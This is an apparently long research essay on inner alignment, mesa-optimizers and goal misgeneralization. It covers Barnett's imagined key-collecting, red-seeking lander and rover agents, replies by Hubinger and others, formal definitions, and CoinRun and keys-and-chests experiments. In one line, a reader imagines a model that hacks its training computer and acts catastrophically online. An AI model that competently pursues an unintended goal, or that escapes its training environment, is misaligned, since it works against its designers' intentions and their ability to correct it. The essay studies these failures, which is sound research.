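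Careful thought does not always involve a search. A commenter on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* gave the example of writing a mathematical proof or a poem one line at a time, guided by intuition. The writer may consider hardly any alternatives and still produce a highly specific result. The commenter suggested the broader term "design", which does not specify how someone arrived at the result.

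### What makes an objective explicit

A person's objective is presumably encoded in the connections between neurons, much as a network's would be in its parameters. Dai also asked whether Barnett counted that as explicit or required something like a written formula. Barnett answered that an objective is explicit only if one could extract it easily. He predicted that extracting any coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

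A problem with Barnett's test is that how easily someone can extract information depends partly on their tools. A better method for reading networks could turn an implicit objective into an explicit one without any change to the network. That does not fit the 2019 paper, in which being an optimizer depends only on the algorithm a system runs.

The thermostat suggests a better test. Turning its dial changes one setting, and everything the thermostat does afterwards serves the new temperature. By analogy, a network's objective would be explicit if changing one part of the network redirected all its plans toward a different end, even if that part were hard to find. *Selection vs Control* describes the opposite case, a system with many sensors and corrections in which no single place represents the target. By this test, a network's parameters could encode an explicit objective, as Dai thought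 they might, but they don't necessarily do so. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which kind of system the human brain is.

An objective could also guide behavior consistently without being explicit in this sense. Another commenter on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* imagined turning one central value into many interlocking heuristics with essentially the same effect. The commenter thought people often do this when they want the benefits of acting on a value without appearing to hold it. Looking for a single stored goal would not reveal a value spread out this way.

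How explicitly AI systems represent their objectives may depend on how people build them. In a discussion of the 2019 definition, one participant expected that if progress came mainly from larger models and more computing power, AI systems would represent objectives roughly as people do. If it came from modular designs, with separate parts for jobs such as observation and search, the participant expected their objectives to be more explicit. The participant thought modular systems would be safer and easier to interpret, but that the other kind would perform better given enough computing power. Large language models owe a great deal to scale, so on this view they should be at least as hard to classify as people.

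### How much search is enough

Another commenter answered Barnett with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all the time, and eats, sleeps and makes friends only when it helps her get out. Carol has no plan to escape but would walk through an open door if she came across one. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends about half an hour, scattered through the day, watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and another half hour before bed thinking hard about how to break out.

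Although Bob's life is much more like Carol's, to a prison architect he is much more like Alice, because both he and Alice look for a way to escape. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together, and if the layers fail independently, the probability of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. This calculation doesn't apply to Bob and Alice, because they look for a plan that makes all the layers fail at once. Alice will probably find one sooner, but the commenter thought this was only a difference of degree. The important question is therefore whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains a non-negligible part of a system's behavior, rather than all of it.

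The story is a good argument that a little search can be enough to create danger, but it doesn't show that search is necessary. A prisoner who memorized a complete escape plan from a former inmate could defeat all five layers without comparing any plans, though someone would have had to work out the plan first.

The wording of the 2019 definition also supports counting Bob as an optimizer. It requires an optimizer to search but allows it to do other things too, and Hubinger and colleagues say that human behavior comes partly from heuristics. This fits Hubinger's later opinion that humans probably count as mesa-optimizers, though not as central examples.

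However, counting part-time searchers makes the category less useful for predicting behavior. A researcher who knew what Alice was searching for could predict almost everything she did. Bob's wish to escape explains what he does in the evenings, but not much about which library books he borrows. People also search for different things at different times, such as a way out of debt in the morning and a good chess move at night, so a person may have no single mesa-objective. Barnett argued that if no one utility function describes people well, anyone who tries to keep them safe by assuming one will make predictable mistakes. Someone who replied to the prisoner story agreed that such systems could be dangerous, but doubted that tools for finding a mesa-objective in a network's parameters would work on a system like Bob.

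### Whether the line has to be sharp

Some people doubt that optimizers differ clearly from other AI systems. One skeptic argued that an AI system that succeeds at a task is already, in a sense, optimizing for it. In the skeptic's view, even a powerful agent trained on a complicated objective would have a fuzzy goal, a cluster of outcomes toward which it pushes the world. The skeptic therefore found it hard to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that pursues the right goal badly.

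Demski's discussion of learning in trained models gives this doubt some support. A weather model might learn that rainy days always come in pairs. A better model learns that longer wet spells are more likely to continue, and a still better one adjusts as these patterns change over the years. Each step only improves the model's predictions, yet by the end it resembles a general learning algorithm. Demski leaned toward thinking that a very good model and a learning algorithm were still meaningfully different. A commenter thought the difference was one of degree.

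A system can choose an action by remembering which actions did well in similar training situations, or by predicting the consequences of each action and ranking them. These methods are different, even if many systems combine them. Barnett's key collector clearly relies on learned rules, and a chess program clearly ranks consequences. Such clear cases are enough to give the word "search" a meaning, just as "hot" has one without an exact temperature at which warm water becomes hot. They do not settle how to classify a network that predicts the consequences of only three or four actions, all suggested by habit. Barnett described human decisions in roughly this way and concluded that people were not mesa-optimizers, whereas Hubinger thought that they probably were.

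## Agents that fail without a misaligned search

Matthew Barnett's objection to the 2019 definition relies on imagined agents that competently do the wrong thing even though no search inside them has the wrong objective. One agent collects keys, another lands a spacecraft by following three rules, and a third runs an excellent search but directs it to the wrong place. Each is harder to classify than the one before, and more like a system that might be dangerous.

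### The key collector

Barnett's game, Chests and Keys, takes place on a grid with walls. An agent picks up a key by moving onto its square, but earns no reward for doing so. It can carry any number of keys, and any key opens any chest. If it moves onto a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the agent earns a reward, and both the key and the chest disappear.

In training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful. An agent that always heads for the nearest key soon bumps into a chest, so it never has to learn to look for one. After training, the proportions are reversed, and an agent that learned only to go for keys keeps picking up keys it has no use for. Barnett compared this to human appetite. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, and people still crave them now that they are plentiful, sometimes enough to harm their ability to reproduce.

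Some invented numbers illustrate how the same habit can be nearly perfect in one maze and nearly worthless in another.

| | Training maze | New maze |
|---|---|---|
| Open squares | 100 | 1,000 |
| Keys | 5 | 300 |
| Chests | 30 | 5 |
| Steps allowed | 50 | 200 |
| Keys picked up by an agent that heads for keys | 5 | 100 |
| Chests opened by an agent that heads for keys | About 4 | About 1 |
| Chests opened by an agent that looks for chests | About 4 | 5 |

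Suppose the key collector needs 10 steps to get from one key to the next in the training maze. Each step has roughly a 30% chance of landing on a chest, so the agent has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of missing every chest on the way. It therefore almost always opens a chest with each key except the fifth, which it reaches on its last step. An agent that looks for chests does no better, because it runs short of keys.

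In the new maze, the key collector finds a key every 2 steps. It crosses 200 squares, each with a 0.5% chance of holding a chest, so it opens about one. The agent that looks for chests picks up keys without looking for them. If it needs 40 steps to reach each chest, it opens all five.

An agent that got lost would also open few chests, but it would not collect 100 keys in a maze ten times larger than any it had seen. Barnett suggested testing for this difference by comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be good evidence that it had learned the wrong aim.

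Whether training produces such an agent may depend on how much of the maze the agent sees. One commenter expected an agent that sees the whole grid to discover the best policy, going to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest. That policy would still work in the new maze. An agent that sees only the 5-by-5 area around it is more likely to learn to grab every key in sight, though the commenter guessed that it would still open any chest it saw. Agents that researchers later trained on such a game did collect too many keys.

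Barnett proposed the game as a way to create a misaligned mesa-optimizer, after Hubinger had suggested building one to study. A commenter doubted that collecting keys would prove that the agent was a mesa-optimizer, since its policy might be too simple, but still called the expected result a good demonstration of an inner alignment failure. This use of the term is broader than the 2019 paper's.

Barnett later used the game to argue against the 2019 definition. A feedforward network, which passes its input through its layers once, could simply output the move that brings the agent closer to the nearest key. He thought that such a network was applying a heuristic and hardly optimizing anything. But he allowed that it might do a very shallow search once a key was in sight, and finding a way around walls could require a deeper one. The argument therefore assumes that an imagined network doesn't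 search, but a real network with the same behavior might.

### The red-seeking lander

Wei Dai asked Barnett for a realistic example of a dangerous failure without a mesa-optimizer. Barnett admitted he had not argued this point adequately and said there was about a 50% chance that he would write a post with detailed examples. He later wrote a post whose main example was the lunar lander.

The example modifies a standard simulation in which a spacecraft fires its thrusters to come down on a landing pad. What makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags. In Barnett's version, the pad is also painted red throughout training. The agent earns its usual reward for landing on the pad, but the rule it learns depends only on the color:

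```
repeat:
    if red ground is to the left:     left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
    if red ground is to the right:    left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
    if red ground is directly below:  both thrusters 35%
```

Programmers call a rule of this form a switch statement. It checks which of several conditions holds and runs the instructions for that condition. Here, uneven thrust moves the craft toward the red ground, and weaker, even thrust lets it descend.

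Suppose the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red. The lander steers into the crater as skillfully as it used to steer to the pad. Barnett called this malign generalization, meaning behavior in a new situation that is so bad by the base objective that outright failure would have been better. He recognized that "catastrophic" might seem too strong for a craft that lands safely in the wrong place, so he offered the alternative example of a lunar vehicle that drives into the red crater when it should have stayed put and waited for instructions.

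The lander is a clearer example than the key collector because the rule is the whole program. The program doesn't list options, predict where a thruster setting will lead, or compute a score. An observer could still say that the lander maximizes its closeness to red ground, but Barnett thought this description would cause more confusion than clarity.

Hubinger has accepted that real agents may work in a similar way. In his AXRP interview (2021), he discussed OpenAI Five, a system trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics, with perhaps a little search, and had no very coherent mesa-objective. But it had a clear behavioral objective, which was to win. Even if his guess about the system's internals was wrong, it shows that he thought an agent could steadily pursue a goal without searching for ways to achieve it.

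### A good search sent to the wrong place

Barnett expected readers to object that an agent as simple as the lander could never do much harm, so he imagined a larger agent with the same outer structure. It observes the world, decides which of several situations it is in, and calls a subroutine for that situation. The subroutines can be arbitrarily sophisticated, with instructions such as "Prove this theorem" or "Compute the fastest route to Paris", and some of them may run powerful searches.

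Suppose a lunar rover has a route planner that takes a destination, compares many rout, and returns the fastest. The outer rule gives the planner the location of the nearest red ground, which is always the landing pad in training but is a crater on the real moon. The planner finds three routes to the crater, which take 90, 70 and 55 minutes, and correctly picks the 55-minute one. A better planner might find a faster route, but the rover would still go to the crater.

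The planner worked correctly, and the fault was in the rule that chose the destination. Barnett concluded that malign generalization need not come from a search that is misaligned with the training objective.

Mixed systems of this kind may be common. In the discussion *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant argues that a system may be more "consequentialist" in some activities than in others, choosing some actions by their predicted effects and others by habit. It might look many moves ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering how people will react. If one of those jokes offended someone, the system's chess search would not be the cause.

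### What the agents refute

Three statements are enough to set out the logic:

- S: the agent runs an internal search.
- M: the objective of that search differs from the base objective.
- F: the agent fails competently in new situations.

| Agent | S | M | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key collector | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| Lander | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| Rover with a route planner | Yes | No, according to Barnett | Yes |
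| Agent that compares plans by whether they end at red ground | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In its most general form, the search claim is that competent failures come only from misaligned searches:

F → (S and M)

One agent that has F but lacks S or M refutes the claim that inner alignment failure requires a misaligned internal search. The lander is such an agent, and so is the key collector if it really doesn't search. The rover is a third counterexample if Barnett's reading of M is right, but the refutation doesn't depend on the rover.

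The search-based definition, by contrast, stipulates that "inner alignment failure" means a case where both S and M hold. The lander is not a counterexample, because the definition doesn't predict how agents will fail. The lander just doesn't count as an inner alignment failure under this definition, since it has no mesa-objective to compare with the reward. Under the behavioral definition, F is enough, so all the agents in the table are ordinary inner alignment failures.

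In his earlier post, Barnett complained that the 2019 definition "excludes perfectly legitimate examples of inner alignment failures", and gave the key collector as one. But the two definitions differ on whether the key collector is a legitimate example, so someone who uses the narrow definition can consistently deny that it is. His complaint works only as an argument that a broader definition would be more useful.

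Barnett was more careful in a later comment. If the other person held that every inner alignment failure has to come from a misaligned search, he wrote, "then my example would be a counterexample to your claim". Readers who take that position as a claim about what goes wrong in trained agents have to give it up or restrict it, but they can keep it as a definition of "inner alignment failure" and still agree with everything Barnett says about the agent.

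The rover also shows that M is less exact than it looks. Its planner ranks routes by how quickly they reach the given destination, but the reward in training was for reaching the pad. Taken literally, these are different objectives, even when the rover goes to the right place. Barnett must therefore mean that the planner ranks routes correctly for the destination it is given. That is a natural way to describe a subroutine, but it leaves open whether to evaluate the planner or the whole rover.

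### The objection that the agent still searches

One commenter questioned whether an agent could compute the fastest route to Paris without a search. The commenter argued that the example works only if none of the agent's subroutines searches over actions and no combination of them amounts to a search when the agent calls them in its usual order.

Another reader considered ants a borderline case of such a combined search. A colony explores its surroundings through the behavior of many ants, whether or not any single ant searches internally. Sometimes this goes wrong and the ants walk in a circle until they die, although nothing obvious in their basic behavior suggests that they would. The reader thought such a failure could also happen without any internal search.

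The first commenter then noticed that Barnett had explicitly allowed subroutines that search, and asked whether this undermined his argument. The commenter imagined an agent that cries when it is in pain, grins when it sees an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action likely to give it the most grandchildren. Removing the two reflexes would hardly change whether people should call the agent an optimizer.

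Barnett replied that his agent did contain a search, but that the misaligned part was the outer structure that called it. The commenter withdrew the objection, explaining that they had taken "without internal search", in Barnett's introduction to his post on malign generalization, to mean agents that do not search at all.

The commenter was right to withdraw it as an objection to what Barnett meant, because finding a search in the rover establishes S, but the search claim also needs M. The grandchildren example still makes a fair point about agents whose behavior comes almost entirely from search. The important difference is that the reflexes in that example occasionally interrupt the search, whereas the rover's outer rule sets the search's goal.

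### Whether the switch is part of the objective

Hubinger replied that he thought Barnett had described ordinary optimization "where the objective is determined by a switch statement", which fits the 2019 framework well. The objective is piecewise, so the agent pursues one end in one situation and a different end in another.

On this view the rover does have a misaligned search, because the search and the rule together make up one optimizer whose objective is to reach red ground. The reward was for reaching the landing pad, so M is true and the rover is a standard case of inner misalignment. Someone who gives this reply classifies the rover differently but can still accept that it fails and that the failure matters.

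Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could say that this person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails. Barnett found this unnatural and asked why one wouldn't simply say that the person follows a switch. One could likewise say that a calculator maximizes the probability of producing whatever output its source code produces, but this objective explains no more than the source code itself.

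Hubinger and colleagues would agree about the calculator, since they consider the same kind of objective useless for a bottle cap. The disagreement is over whether a piecewise objective is equally useless. Hubinger saw no reason to expect objectives to be continuous, and thought a simple switch was easy to understand, so most of the difficulty would still lie in the optimization. Barnett was thinking of longer rules, with nested conditions repeated in loops. Hubinger felt Barnett was missing his point, and the two agreed to continue by video call.

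We can test a proposed objective by checking whether it predicts what the agent will do when its usual method stops working. Suppose the coin lands heads and a medical school then closes. If the person compares plans for becoming a doctor, they will apply to a different school. Similarly, if rocks block the 55-minute route, the rover will take the 70-minute route to the same crater. "Reach red ground" predicts this correctly, so it is more than a description made up after the fact.

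The lander fails this test. Suppose an engineer accidentally swaps the wires to its two thrusters. When red ground is to the left, the rule now pushes the craft to the right, and it keeps doing so as the red ground gets farther away. An agent that compared thruster settings by their predicted results would reverse its commands if it knew about the swap. The lander has no step that could use that knowledge. Hubinger's reply therefore works quite well for the rover but not for the lander, because a piecewise objective needs a search that uses it.

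A puzzle that Daniel Filan posed on AXRP also supports including the switch in the rover's objective. A programmer writes a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which stands for the length of a path, and another called "my_maximizer". By mistake, the maximizer minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's mesa-objective is the negative of the function labeled as its utility. Identifying a program's objective therefore requires knowing what the rest of the program does with its score. By the same reasoning, the rover's whole objective includes the rule that supplies the destination as well as "get to the given destination quickly".

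In the same interview, Filan asked whether someone who plans to play Go, and then plans moves during the game, contains a second optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because the person probably uses the same machinery for both and is one optimizer "optimizing for different things at different points". A rover that plans a route to red ground in the morning and a route to its charger at night would also count as one optimizer.

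This makes the rover a weaker counterexample than Barnett thought, but the 2019 framework still doesn't work in every case. A person can state and use a piecewise objective with three conditions, but if a rule has ten thousand conditions, many of which depend on earlier actions, the "objective" might be as long as the program. Barnett's calculator is then a fair comparison, even if there is a search under each condition. Hubinger was more worried about agents whose own optimization repeatedly changes their objective. He thought humans seem to work this way, and that AI systems might too.

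### Whether the lander is mistaken

One could also reply that the lander wants to land on the pad but mistakes the crater for it. It would then have failed because of a perceptual error, like a pilot who lands on the wrong runway in fog. In the terms of Hubinger's 2020 post, this would be a failure of the lander's capabilities rather than its objective. Anyone who replies this way denies F, because they treat the landing in the crater as an incompetent attempt to reach the pad.

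Barnett used the word "mistaken" himself but warned that it treats the lander too much like a person. The lander was right about where the red ground was, but people didn't want it to go there. He thought one could equally well describe it as having a goal contrary to theirs. He also concluded that, because the failure isn't purely an error about the facts, nobody should expect the lander to correct itself as it learns more about the world.

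A commenter agreed that the lander can be described as having either a false belief or a contrary goal. But if it is so easy to switch between the two descriptions, the commenter argued, then talk of the lander's goals is probably just as anthropomorphic as talk of its mistakes. The commenter didn't have a better description to offer.

Each description leads to a wrong prediction about the lander. If it wanted to land between the flags and the paint only confused it, a clear view of the flags should help. It would not, because the lander's rule does not depend on the flags, and it has no belief about them to correct. If its goal were to reach red ground, it should look for another way to get there when its thrusters are miswired, but it does not.

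That is a problem for anyone who wants to classify failures as errors of belief or of purpose, but the behavioral definition doesn't depend on that classification. It covers any agent that competently heads for something other than the intended end, and the lander does this as long as its thrusters work normally. The incompetent pilot in fog would probably land in different wrong places on different days, whereas the lander reliably goes to red ground. The perception reply therefore doesn't remove the lander from the list of competent failures, although it is a useful warning against reading too much into the word "goal".

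### Whether the examples matter

The replies described so far try to reclassify Barnett's agents. Others accept that an agent can fail competently without a misaligned search but doubt that this is important. Among these, Dai asked for a realistic example, and Hubinger said that simple examples are easy to construct but that abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seem to require optimization.

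The remark changes what a counterexample has to show. If D means that a failure is dangerous, the restricted search claim is:

(D and F) → (S and M)

If the claim is only that dangerous failures require a misaligned search, a counterexample must be dangerous and have no misaligned search. The key collector does not qualify, because collecting too many keys in a computer game is harmless. Neither does the lander, because its rule can do little except follow a color.

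Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the narrow definition, were never much surprised by simple failures. They point out that a few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training doesn't need to produce a search for it. They thought many models in 2019 worked better as networks of finely tuned heuristics, and they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems. By their account, an agent like the key collector was the normal product of training at the time.

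On AXRP, Filan raised the more extreme case of a table that stored every answer of a dangerous mesa-optimizer. The table would behave identically and be just as big a problem without searching, so he asked whether "mesa-optimizer" was the right category. Hubinger answered that training was very unlikely to produce such a table, though he did not say it would be safe. It would need an enormous amount of space, and it would have to store what the optimizer would do in situations that never came up in training.

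This is a strong reply to the table but a weak one to the lander, because the lander's rule is three lines long and covers any landscape with red ground in it, including ones that never appeared in training. An agent can go wrong consistently without storing each wrong action. Dismissing agents like the lander requires arguing that such short rules cannot produce dangerous abilities, which is a separate question from how much space a table needs.

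Hubinger told Filan that mesa-optimizers might not include every model worth worrying about, though he thought they covered a large variety. This is a claim about which models pose most of the danger, so a single imagined agent cannot refute it. Among Barnett's examples, the rover comes closest to a counterexample to the restricted claim, because its subroutines could be as powerful as any search. But Hubinger can also reclassify the rover as a misaligned optimizer more plausibly than he can the other agents.

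## Definitions based on behavior in new situations

Barnett's agents have different internal mechanisms, but in a new setting they all remain skillful while working toward the wrong outcome. A definition can be based on this shared behavior without specifying the mechanism that produces it.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished benign failures, in which a system stops acting capably in a new situation, from malign ones, in which it acts capably toward an end nobody intended. Hjalmar Wijk adapted "malign" into the phrase "malign generalization", which Barnett then used in the discussion of his 2019 post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* Barnett thought researchers should describe the failure by the behavior they would observe while they lack a good theory of how such agents work.

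The meaning shifted slightly. Barnett later called a generalization malign if outright failure would have been better. His own key collector may not meet that standard because, with the invented numbers given earlier, it opens about one chest in the new maze, while an agent stuck in a corner opens none. Christiano's wording requires only capable behavior toward the wrong end, so it covers the key collector.

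*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that meets the stricter standard. In training, the agent earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order, often alongside a bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalized repeatedly, although its observations included its past rewards. An agent moving at random would have done much better. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a benign failure.

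### Robustness in two dimensions

Robustness usually means how well a system keeps performing when conditions change. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note that came out of work on the 2019 paper, proposed splitting this into two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment.

A small calculation shows why one number can mislead. Suppose that an agent in the new mazes reaches whatever it heads for with probability c. It heads for a door with probability a, and otherwise for a red bucket. A door is worth 1, a bucket −1, and getting lost 0. The agent's expected score is:

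c·a − c·(1 − a) = c(2a − 1)

If a is 0.9, raising c from 0.5 to 1 raises the expected score from 0.4 to 0.8. If a is 0.1, the same improvement in skill lowers the score from −0.4 to −0.8. Mikulik concluded that people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

Mikulik wrote about mesa-optimizers, but neither of his two axes depends on search, and Hubinger's later terms "capability robustness" and "objective robustness" apply to any model. Mikulik also admitted he had no obvious way to measure either axis.

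### Two meanings of outer alignment

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, used "inner alignment failure" to mean that an AI system generalizes catastrophically when circumstances change, acting as though it had an objective other than the intended one. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system runs an explicit optimization algorithm. Replying to the story of the three prisoners, Shah described the risk that a system's "capabilities might generalize without its objective generalizing". He used "objective" in the sense of the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had goals.

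In 2021 Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco named the two ways of dividing up the alignment problem. In the objective-focused approach, which they traced to Hubinger and colleagues, designers first specify the right objective and then make sure the model adopts it. In the generalization-focused approach, which they credited to Shah, designers first get the behavior they want in training and then make sure the model behaves acceptably everywhere else.

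Hubinger and Shah both call the first step outer alignment, but they mean different things by it. For Hubinger, a reward is outer aligned if a model that performed optimally on it, after perfect training on unlimited data, would be aligned. For Shah, the reward only has to produce the wanted behavior in the training situations.

Suppose people want an agent to reach doors, and in training every door is red and nothing else is. One team rewards the agent for reaching a door, and another rewards it for reaching something red. After training, both teams' agents walk to a red bucket.

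| Training reward | Objective-focused approach | Generalization-focused approach |
|---|---|---|
| "Reach a door" | Inner failure if the agent searches, otherwise a failure of objective robustness | Inner failure |
| "Reach something red" | Outer failure | Inner failure |

The two rewards agree throughout training, so if the teams used the same random seed, their agents ended up with identical parameters. The objective-focused approach therefore gives two diagnoses of the same agent, based on how each reward would have scored mazes that nobody used. Koch and Langosco think this favors the other approach, because designers can check only how the model behaves in the situations they have.

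But the difference between the rewards matters again when somebody tries to fix the agent. If both teams add mazes with blue doors and red buckets, the first team's reward will correct the agent, while the second team's will reinforce the mistake. The objective-focused diagnosis correctly predicts which team's repair will work.

The generalization-focused approach also works poorly for bad behavior that begins before training ends. One reader asked how to classify a model that hacks the computer it is training on and starts doing catastrophic things over the internet. Because this happens during training, it seems to count as an outer failure under this approach, even if the reward was faultless.

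### Two formal definitions

The first version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues used the term "objective robustness failure". The 2022 version adopted Shah's term, "goal misgeneralization", and added a formal definition based on comparing two explanations of an agent's path through its environment. One explanation treats the system as an agent with some reward function R. The other treats it as a device, a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

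p_agent(path) = the sum over R of p(path | R) × prior(R)

p_device(path) = the sum over d of p(path | d) × prior(d)

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its paths there. The second condition means that some goal explains the policy's movements better than a simple rule does.

Langosco and colleagues tested the formula on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were the accessible squares, and a device could observe only the type of square directly in front of it. The formula gave a 0.9999 probability of being agent-like to paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 to paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route. The researchers generated all these paths with a short program rather than a trained network, so the test shows that the formula can sort clear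 cases. They did not apply it to their trained agents because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

An "agent" under this definition need not use search. The lander that follows red ground does no search, yet the goal "reach red ground" would explain its path far better than a device, or simple rule, based only on the square ahead. If devices could also use the direction of the nearest red ground, one of them would be the lander's own rule, and it might explain the path better than the goal does. Whether the lander counts as an agent therefore depends on what information the researcher allows a device to use.

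Shah and colleagues built their definition from two other ideas. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a small amount of tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things hold in the new setting:

- The model is capable of the intended task.
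- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

The definition by Langosco and colleagues doesn't include the first condition. Shah and colleagues added it because they would call the failure a capability failure if the model couldn't do the intended task at all. They describe their account of capability as provisional, since "a small amount of tuning" is hard to define precisely.

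This definition covers very different mechanisms. In one example, researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables. Given "6 + 2" next, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. It could do the arithmetic, but its behavior fit the goal of asking at least one question first. The "training" consisted of examples in the prompt, without reinforcement learning.

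An imagined flight-booking assistant is at the other extreme. It scores every available flight with an explicit formula and books the one with the highest score. Its user dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant has learned weights of 1, −5 and 2 from her past choices, and these explain those choices equally well. When given new options, it books an expensive night flight. This assistant looks like a small case of a misaligned search because it compares options by a stored objective, whereas Gopher's behavior can be explained without assuming that it searched for anything.

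Neither group treats mesa-optimization as necessary for goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They add that a mesa-optimizer could cause trouble even with the correct objective, for example if a prediction system makes its predictions come true. Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization. This is slightly too broad, because a mesa-optimizer with the right objective need not misgeneralize.

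### The moved coin

CoinRun became the standard demonstration. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, using feedforward networks that received only pixels as input. An agent started at the left, had to get past obstacles and enemies, and earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin that was always at the right end. In the test levels, the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still crossed the levels skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

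An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it anyway, because the coin is somewhere along the way. The raw success rate is therefore weak evidence of what the agent is heading for, and researchers need to know how often an agent that ignored the coin would collect it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report such a comparison in *CoinRun*. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude baseline that moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-percentage-point difference could come from the trained agent being better at staying alive, since an agent that falls into lava never reaches the later coins. Armstrong and colleagues also saw individual runs in which the agent jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

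A fairer baseline is an equally skilled agent that can't see the coin. Shah and colleagues made this comparison in a replication that used a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Averaged over ten training runs, their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues had found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that treated it as invisible would. The results differ a little, but both support the conclusion that the agents mostly just moved to the right.

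The agents might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right, since the coin had always been beside a wall. To distinguish these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent passed through and kept going right.

The training method uses a second output, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. In the same test, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was next to the wall and hardly changed when the coin was added or removed. A researcher who read the critic as the agent's objective would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Something inside a network that looks like an objective may therefore fail to predict what the network does. The result is not evidence about a mesa-objective, because the critic helps to train the policy but does not determine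 its actions.

Varying the coin's position in training helped in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, and it also worked for Shah and colleagues. Shah and colleagues only had to vary the position within the last fifth of each training level for their agents to handle coins anywhere in a level.

Later work makes it less certain that CoinRun is a failure of goals rather than perception. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested policies that decided, at each step, whether to hand control to an expert. A policy that received the screen as input handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A policy that received only the CoinRun agent's internal representation did so 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. This suggests that the agent's internal representation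 didn't include the coin.

If so, it is odd to say that the agent preferred the end of the level to the coin. Koch and Langosco conceded that their agents could be described as unable to pursue coins, but they found it more natural to say that the agents had a robust ability to cross levels and the wrong objective. Under the definition by Shah and colleagues, the answer depends on whether brief tuning would bring out coin-seeking. Armstrong and colleagues gave some evidence that it would. They continued training for only 100,000 steps in the new levels, using a reward function that their proprietary method had inferred and a person had chosen from two candidates. The agent's success rate rose to 71.70%, and it began turning back for coins it had passed. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting that method, but the speed of the change matters more here than the method's merits.

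### Too many keys

Langosco and colleagues also turned Barnett's game into an experiment. They adapted a maze game so that the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The detour delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return.

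This agent pursued keys less exclusively than the one Barnett had imagined. Langosco and colleagues described its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Unlike CoinRun, the game had no wrong goal that matched the reward perfectly in training. Keys were merely useful for opening chests, and they were more frequent than the rewards, which may have made it easier for the agent to learn to pursue keys.

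The agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures in the top right corner of the screen, where the game shows the keys an agent is carrying. An observer could call this further evidence that it wanted keys, or simply a failure to understand the screen. Both descriptions seem right, so a definition that requires choosing between them is hard to apply here.

### A later definition that starts from the proxy

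Abdel Sadek and colleagues' 2025 definitions start with two given reward functions, the true goal and a proxy, rather than inferring a goal from behavior. A training level fails to distinguish the two if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level distinguishes them if some policy that is optimal for the proxy performs badly on the true goal. The dangerous case is a shift from training levels that mostly do not distinguish the goals to new levels that mostly do. The definitions do not refer to what happens inside the agent.

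They also yield a positive result, alongside the earlier negative one that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Regret is the gap between an agent's expected return in a level and the best possible expected return there. A red-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in mazes with only red doors but a regret of 1 in a maze with a blue door and a red bucket. Training could minimize the largest regret, with an adversary picking the mazes, instead of maximizing the average return over a fixed mix of mazes. The adversary would then show the red-seeking agent almost nothing but blue doors.

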